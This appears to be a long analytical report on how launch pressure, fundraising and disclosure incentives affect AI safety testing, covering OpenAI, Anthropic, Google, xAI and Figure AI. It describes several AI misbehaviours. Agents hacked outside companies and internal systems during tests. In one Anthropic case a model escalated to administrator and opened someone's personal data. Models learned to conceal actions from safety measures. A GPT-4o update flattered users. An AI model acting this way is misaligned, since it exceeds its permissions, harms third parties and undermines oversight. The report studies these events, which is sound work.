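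The two sides agree on the main facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan was sensible because it gave OpenAI a safer option without cancelling anything. It also let OpenAI launch something in May whatever the tests found. But the plan would have worked only if a hurried test could find a problem and the advisers had time to recognise it. No public evidence suggests that the week's tests missed a catastrophic danger (the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a different fault), but a good outcome doesn't prove that the test was adequate, especially for a model that staff expected to pass anyway.

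Two former employees made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". Saunders had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark is evidence of a general pattern rather than of how those tests were run.

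The reported cause was a product date that OpenAI had set for itself. None of the people quoted blamed a funding round.

### Days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models, including o3. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. People involved told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be more cautious as its models improved, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

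The comparison with GPT-4 may not be quite fair. The six months covered a whole testing programme, while "days" was the time that testers had with a new model. By 2025, OpenAI also had tests and tools that it had been building since GPT-4. A fair comparison would need the number of people, attempts and repairs in each case. Still, OpenAI would need a lot of automation to replace six months of work in a week.

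OpenAI credited automation for its faster testing, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is a reasonable defence for tests that a computer can run and grade. But the report also complained that OpenAI had done its specialised misuse tests, with fine-tuning and custom data, only on older and weaker models. In the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for such tests, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods. Both claims could be true, but automation doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't run these tests on the new models.

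Sources also objected that OpenAI had tested checkpoints rather than the final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the versions it released. A small change in training probably wouldn't turn a model that knows little about viruses into one that knows a lot. Such a change could more easily affect whether the model refuses a dangerous request, so safeguards most need a final check.

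OpenAI released o3 later that month, along with a smaller model, o4-mini. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and decided that neither model reached the "High" danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The group may well have been right, but weak elicitation lowers scores, so a rushed test is most likely to err by placing a model below a threshold it has reached.

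The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, saying that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM mentioned OpenAI's $300 billion valuation only as a measure of the company's size.

### What outside testers got in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers usually have less control over the schedule than a company's own testers. Depending on the developer and the model, they may get more than 20 working days of access before a release or none at all. Developers and testers publish the length of access irregularly, and the figures below all concern OpenAI, so they can't show whether its competitors give testers more time.

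| Model | Outside tester | Time | Version and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access began a week before release | An earlier checkpoint |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Several reviewers | Several weeks | OpenAI's methods and test records, for review |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Several organisations, including METR | No number of days in OpenAI's summary | Early checkpoints; for some testers, versions without safeguards or access to the model's reasoning |
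| GPT-5.5 (2026) | AISI | Six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak; total period not stated | The safeguards, but no proper test of the final version |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | A near-final version, with visible reasoning for two of the days |

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, had access to GPT-4.5 for at most a week before its public release. It could report on the checkpoint it received, but it had little time to investigate a surprising result and no time to repeat the work on the released version before launch.

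Apollo had three days to METR's week, but it had some advantages. It tested a version close to the final one, could run tests at high volume, and could read the model's reasoning for two days. Without that reasoning, it would have struggled to tell how often Astra suspected it was being tested. Apollo had six test environments to run, which left half a day for each if it ran them one at a time. It also lacked access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model.

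The gpt-oss review lasted longest, but the reviewers only examined OpenAI's methods and results and recommended changes. They did not rerun the main experiments because, according to OpenAI, few outsiders have the equipment to fine-tune a model on that scale. Although a long review like this can catch a bad method, a short independent test may find problems the developer never thought to look for.

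OpenAI said in November 2025 that it gives outside testers early checkpoints and, where a test requires it, models with fewer safeguards. Testers have more days if they start with an early checkpoint, but that model may still change, and waiting for the final version leaves them less time. A developer could give them an early checkpoint to prepare on and then reserve a fixed number of days for testing the final version, but this works only if the developer keeps those days when training overruns.

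OpenAI did not say why Apollo had three days, and a reason can't be inferred from METR's short notice on GPT-4.5 either. A rival, a product date or a financing round could have led to either short period, but so could an unplanned late checkpoint.

### From one launch to the next

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

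Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. If OpenAI had spent six months testing each of those models, as it did with GPT-4, it would usually have had one or two others in testing at the same time. Robinson described a pace that leaves little time between launches to change how the company works, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o and o3 were about individual tests that were cut short.

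Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where a single human mistake should not be able to cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he described his colleagues as smart and hardworking, and did not accuse them of laziness or bad faith. He mainly blamed OpenAI's culture, particularly its confidence that it can fix problems as they appear. In the published accounts of his essay, he does not attribute the company's pace to a particular rival or financing.

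OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

That week, OpenAI shelved a new version of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reports. OpenAI cancelled the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its developer conference, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. The company also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The cancellation shows that OpenAI can put a test result ahead of a launch date. But the tests had caught this failure. Robinson worries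 about the failures that tests miss, and one cancellation is little evidence about those.

### The argument over iterative deployment

Robinson wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, which means fixing problems as they appear in use. The 3/n formula provides the best argument for this. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions. Testers would need about 300,000 clean sessions to rule out a rate that high, which would take nearly 14 years at 60 a day. If 100,000 people each use the model once a day, the failure will appear about once a day. Automated tests can reach 300,000 sessions, but they cover only the situations that a person or program included, and real users come up with others.

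Regular releases let a company practice fixing problems while its models are still fairly weak. A company that kept its models private for years might release a far more capable one with no experience of how people misuse its models.

Robinson accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He objects that learning this way requires failures, which do more damage as the models become more capable. If repairs halve the number of serious failures with each new generation of models, but each failure does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by half every generation and is about five times as high after four, even though failures become rarer. If repairs reduced failures by three quarters each time, expected harm would fall.

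The disagreement is partly about whether the ability to repair failures is growing faster than the damage each one causes, and nobody has good figures for either. It is also about whether some failures would be too large to recover from, which would matter even if the average failure did little damage. Iterative deployment makes most sense for mistakes that are small, visible and easy to reverse, such as a chatbot giving bad cooking advice. It makes much less sense for a model that can break into hospital networks, because switching it off afterwards does not restore the patients' records.

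华尔街见闻 reported that reactions to the essay divided along these lines. Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. The influential X commentator roon called iterative deployment a great success. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, pointed out that aviation had much longer to learn from its accidents than AI companies will have.

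Robinson's main example complicates both positions. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a later failure, according to 华尔街见闻's retelling of the essay, a monitoring system flagged a model in training, but the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since placed stricter controls on training, testing and internal use. More weeks of testing before launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Without better containment, the extra weeks would have given the agents more time to get out.

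## How warnings are overruled when a launch is due

A safety test can delay a launch only if the people in charge act on the result. Sometimes they get a warning in time and go ahead anyway. This can be reasonable, because testers raise many concerns that come to nothing and delays cost money.

### Weighing a warning against the cost of delay

A company that cares only about its own money should delay a launch if

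q × L > C

Here q is the chance of a serious failure that the delay would avert, L is the company's loss from that failure, and C is the cost of the delay. The highest q the company will tolerate is therefore C/L. If L is $1 billion and a two-week delay costs $10 million in lost sales, the company will launch at any risk up to 1%, or up to 5% if the delay costs $50 million.

A share sale can easily account for the extra $40 million, because a company selling $10 billion of new shares would raise that much less if news of the delay lowered the price by 0.4%. In the extreme case, a start-up that will run out of cash unless it closes a funding round could lose everything by waiting. C is then as large as L, so the company will accept almost any risk.

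A coming deal can also raise L, but only for failures that would come to light before it closes.

The chance that delay would avert a failure, q, is smaller than the chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, and two more weeks of testing would find and fix it half the time, q is 5%. A company with weak testing gains less by waiting, so its managers have a reason to launch even when they are worried.

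How much a warning should raise q depends on how often testers give false alarms. Suppose managers put q at 0.5% before they hear from the testers, and the testers object to 60% of the launches that would go badly. With L still at $1 billion, Bayes' rule gives these results after an objection:

| Share of harmless launches that testers object to | q after an objection | Decision if delay costs $10 million | Decision if delay costs $50 million |
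|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | Delay | Delay |
| 20% | 1.5% | Delay | Launch |
| 40% | 0.7% | Launch | Launch |

In the middle row, the same objection from the same testers stops the launch in an ordinary month but not when a delay would be expensive.

The rule leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose a failure would do $20 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $1 billion. If a delay costs $50 million, the company will tolerate a 5% risk of failure. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would tolerate only 0.25%. At a risk of 2%, it expects to lose $20 million by launching and $50 million by waiting, so it launches, even though the total expected damage is $400 million. Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because the owners of a company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, however much harm its product does.

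A delay also affects people outside the company. Patients may suffer if a useful medical model arrives late, but customers who use a rival's equally good model for two weeks lose very little. A delay can therefore harm the company more or less than it harms society.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its unusually detailed postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the launch. The software developer Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with this one.

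The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

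A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The order reverses when the weight on user ratings passes about 29%, so a team can end up rewarding flattery without deciding to.

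OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Results on its offline evaluations, or fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

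Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

An update had scored well, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

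The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to flattery, so the trial could have gone well even if the update had made the model more flattering but no more helpful. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a rise in approval was partly a sign that the training had worked as designed. The testers' impressions were vague, but the testers were looking for something other than approval.

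OpenAI seems to have underestimated both the chance that the update would fail and the harm a failure could do. It wrote that it had not been focusing on how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI does not mention a rival, an investor or a fixed date as a reason for going ahead. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, so a week's delay would probably have mattered little.

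The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can reverse this kind of mistake quickly, but by then users may already have made decisions based on the model's advice.

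OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality changes as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The first promise matters most because, if it had already been in force, the testers' doubts could have outweighed the user trial.

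OpenAI wrote this account after it knew the outcome, and it chose what to include. It did not name the people who made the decision or report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers had often objected to harmless updates, overruling them could have been reasonable. But OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that its own experts had doubts, so that part of the account is probably reliable.

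### Figure AI and the plan shown to investors

A lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI describes much more specific warnings that are more closely connected to fundraising. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed it in federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure denies his claims, and the events inside the company described below are his allegations.

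Gruendel joined Figure in the autumn of 2024 and says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessments for the robots. According to the lawsuit described in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Gruendel also alleges that Adcock asked early in 2025 what it would take to put the robots in people's homes, but did not attend the meeting Gruendel called about another plan he had written in response.

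Figure also asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who later funded the company, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio. Gruendel's lawyers say the plan "contributed to their decision to invest" and that Figure "gutted" it the same month it closed the funding round. Gruendel says he warned the company's leaders that downgrading the plan "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

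In July 2025, he tested how hard one of the robots could hit and calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. He pressed for an emergency stop button to protect staff, and says the company cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the work. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, adds the allegation that managers blocked several safety measures because those measures would have made the robot less impressive to investors.

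Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September, days after his most detailed written warnings, and cited a "change in business direction". On 16 September, Figure (2025) announced that investors had committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Press accounts of the complaint don't give the month the round closed. But if Gruendel objected to the cuts while still employed there, as he says, Figure must have made them before announcing the round.

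A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would disprove his claims in court, according to Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the $10,000 raise and the praise for his "impact" that Gruendel says he received weeks earlier. Figure's lawyers could point out that Gruendel publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in June, although his post was about the robot's battery.

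California law may help Gruendel. According to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), one of the statutes he relies on presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of another reason for the dismissal.

A court could decide this employment case without ruling on whether Figure misled investors. An honest change of plan is not fraud. Evidence would be much more serious if it showed that Figure never meant to follow the plan, or dropped it while investors were still relying on it. The investors might also have known about the changes and accepted them.

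If Gruendel is right, fundraising affected safety in two ways. Before the deal, investors wanted to see a safety plan, so Figure had a reason to produce one. Once they had committed their money, the plan no longer helped persuade them, and following it would have slowed the move into homes.

None of Gruendel's claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure had meanwhile kept working to bring its robots into homes. In September it reported that they had completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes that were new to them, which measures how useful the robots are but not how safe they are around people.

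Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in a California state court, which is also only an allegation. He says the company fired him in September 2025 before he was due to present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

### Google's Bard advert

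Google made a simpler mistake while promoting Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. An advert posted on Twitter on 6 February 2023 showed someone asking Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004, Quartz reported, and the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the error.

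Alphabet's shares fell 9% on 8 February, wiping out $100 billion of market value, after Google's new AI chatbot made a mistake in a demo ad (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). The mistake may not explain the whole fall, since investors were also worried that Google was behind Microsoft, which was promoting ChatGPT's technology.

Google missed a check that would have cost almost nothing. An ordinary Google search gave the right answer, as astronomers pointed out in replies quoted in Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error*. If the check had taken $1,000 of staff time and Google had expected an error to cost it only $10 million, the check would have been worthwhile at any risk of error above one in 10,000. Chatbots in 2023 made factual errors far more often than that.

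Google responded that the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week with our Trusted Tester program", according to PC Gamer's *Google's new AI didn't do a racism*. So Google published the advert before, or just as, it began this outside testing. As with the Gemini video ten months later, competition explains the hurry better than fundraising does.

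### Reversals and delays in 2026

Several developers have since had to repair or withdraw something soon after releasing it. In April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse at programming. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, reports that Anthropic published a postmortem on 23 April confirming that one cause was a system prompt instruction telling its new model, Opus 4.7, to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Anthropic also blamed a lower default reasoning setting and a bug that cleared the model's memory in old sessions. It had reversed or fixed all three problems by 20 April.

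OpenAI had a similar problem the following month. On 15 May, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its programming tool Codex, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for 48 hours. He announced a fix the next day. These failures wasted customers' time and money, but they were visible and reversible, so they suited iterative deployment.

According to Raj (2026) in *This Week in AI Dev*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The government cited national security, and Anthropic complied the same day. The managers who had approved the launch could not overrule this order, though they could have ignored a tester's objection.

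That summer, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra before launching it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this was perhaps the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model's development because of concerns about hacking. By then, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had broken into some of its own systems during testing. The pause was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the Axios report.

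When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its safety tests that autumn, cancelling it just before a conference must have been expensive, though OpenAI could still sell the original Astra. It had kept a similar fallback for GPT-4o in 2024. A company with an alternative ready loses less by delaying a launch, so it can act on a warning more easily.

### Who had the warning, and who could act on it

| Case | Who had the warning | What form it took | Could they stop the launch or plan? | What happened |
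|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | A feeling that the model was slightly off | Apparently not on their own | OpenAI launched, then withdrew the update |
| Figure AI, 2025 (alleged) | The head of product safety | Force measurements and written complaints | No, by his account | Figure cut back the plan and dismissed him |
| Bard advert, 2023 | Anyone who looked up the answer | A published fact | Google's marketing managers could have | Google ran the advert |
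| Claude programming problems, 2026 | Users, after release | Complaints | No | Anthropic reversed the changes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US government | A legal order | Yes, after release | Anthropic suspended both models |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Break-ins during testing, then failed safety tests on a later version | Yes | OpenAI paused some work and cancelled the later version |

Vague warnings are easy to overrule, and the GPT-4o testers might have had more success with a test that measured sycophancy. But Gruendel says he had measurements and his managers ignored them. If so, better measurements would not have been enough without someone who had the power to stop the plan. OpenAI's managers had that power over Astra, and by then they were also dealing with break-ins, which are harder to dismiss than a prediction.

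These cases can't show how often companies ignore good warnings, because an overruled warning usually becomes public only if the launch goes badly or an employee sues. When managers overrule a false alarm and nothing happens, they have no reason to publish a postmortem. Companies also have more reason to publicise a delay that makes them look careful than a close decision to launch.

A company could learn more from its launches by asking testers to estimate the chance of a serious failure before each one and write it down. Managers would record why they accepted or rejected the testers' advice. If testers gave a 5% chance of serious failure to each of 40 launches that went ahead, about two should fail seriously. If eight did, managers would have good reason to take the next 5% warning more seriously, even with a deal about to close.

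## What companies disclose about their tests, and when

Records like these normally stay inside the company, and outsiders mostly see what a developer chooses to publish. A developer can withhold bad results, but an old argument in economics holds that outsiders will infer from the omission that the results were bad.

### Why silence ought to look bad

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each develop a version of the argument. Suppose five AI companies have run the same safety test and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Outsiders know that every company has a score and that none can lie about it, but see only the published scores.

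Suppose five companies score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 on a test. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume that each scored the average, 50, so the companies with 75 and 100 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 25, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two average 12.5, so the company with 25 also publishes. Only the company with 0 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

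Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this breaks down if outsiders don't know whether a company has a result. A company with a bad score can then pass for one that never ran the test. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of having run it, and outsiders expect an untested model to score 50. The silent companies are the untested ones (50% of all companies) and the tested ones that scored 0 or 25 (20%). Their average is (0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 12.5)/0.7, or about 39. A company that scored 25 therefore looks better if it stays silent, while one that scored 50 still publishes.

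| Chance that a company ran the test | Scores it hides | Score outsiders assume if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 and 25 | 39 |
| 10% | 0 and 25 | 48 |

Outsiders' estimates in this model are right on average, but outsiders can't tell a company that found a problem from one that never looked. A company does best by testing in private and publishing only good results. In the 50% row, outsiders' estimates for such a company average about 61, compared with 39 for a company that never runs the test. If companies had to list the tests they ran, even without the results, the top row would apply instead.

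Silence about a test result also stops looking bad if outsiders couldn't judge the result anyway. They can't see how much effort went into a safety test, so a company that worked hard on one gains little by publishing "We found no dangerous abilities". Readers of OpenAI's FrontierMath score had a similar problem, since few knew that OpenAI had paid for the test. Companies also sometimes have a good reason to stay silent, because a full account of how a safeguard failed could help attackers.

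People may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, and another player had to guess it. When the first player kept quiet, the second tended to guess too high, so hiding a low number often helped the first player.

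### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after paying subscribers began using the model, and a fuller one on 28 April.

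OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". A month later, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3. Those are fair reasons for a shorter report, but a weaker model can still have its own faults. Within days of the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, when fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers at a substantially higher rate than GPT-4o did after the same training.

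xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card on 20 August, 42 days later. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. In Dye's terms, he moved xAI from the 50% row to the top one, and outsiders should have become more suspicious. When the card did appear, it included scores above those of human experts on practical virology questions, which customers might have liked to know about in July.

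OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra included unflattering material, such as the malicious actions that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen in its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the index. Reviewers found no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a danger threshold.

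xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. The institute sent it on 20 April and closed its evidence on 3 June, while xAI's owner, SpaceX, was preparing an IPO that SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* expected later in June. Lawyers may have advised silence during the quiet period. But Anthropic filed its own draft prospectus on 1 June and still answered the survey, so an approaching IPO doesn't rule out a reply.

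### What the indices measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, including training data, energy use, tests and government contracts. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

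The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because six companies also covered in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points, with OpenAI losing 14 and Meta 29. Harder questions might explain much of it. The index also rewards effort at filling in forms, since companies that wrote their own reports for it scored considerably higher than those, like Anthropic and xAI, whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

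The equal weighting of indicators is a more serious limit for safety testing. One indicator covers whether a developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results with the release. A developer that misses it loses one point, the same as for not disclosing how much water it used in training.

Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish some test results, but often with too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If disclosing little made a company look bad, IBM's score of 95 should have put pressure on all of them to disclose more.

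The AI Safety Index attempts to grade companies on safety. Seven outside experts review evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators and give letter grades in six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averages the grades. In July 2026, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The reviewers choose their own weights and rely mainly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety work. A careful but secretive company could therefore get the same grade as a careless one. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

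Counting the survey toward the grades at least puts companies that don't respond at a disadvantage, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. The Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure" against incentives that may reward profits over safety. It is unclear whether customers or investors consider the grades.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced its draft filing on 1 June 2026 under the SEC's Rule 135, which limits a company to a few basic facts about a planned offering. That month, PitchBook still listed founder control among the unknowns that the prospectus would have to settle. Anthropic made the document public on 26 October, 147 days after filing the draft with the SEC.

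The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. At 240 words a minute, an investor would need nearly five hours to read it.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It had already announced in July that its models had hacked three companies during testing, so the main news was already public.

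Anthropic was also frank about the limits of its tests. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, and the company told investors that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The models also do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. For investors, this means a good test result may be less informative in future than it is now.

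The company was more careful about whether safety might delay a release. It acknowledged that its success depends on having the most capable models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quoted Anthropic's warning that regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Investors reading that warning would think of delay as something a government might impose on the whole industry. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety".

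Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". Its sentence on human extinction supports both views. Few companies have ever mentioned such a risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic wrote only that people inside and outside the company had raised "concerns". Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

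At a model launch a few weeks before the prospectus, Anthropic promised customers 85% fewer interventions by its safeguards on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The prospectus described the company's safeguards as "incomplete" and liable to fail, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Both statements could be true. The safeguards might have become better at leaving harmless questions alone, but to know that, a customer would need to see how often they block harmless questions and how often they let harmful ones through.

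The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) answer PitchBook's question about control. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. New shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to force faster releases, though they can sell their shares.

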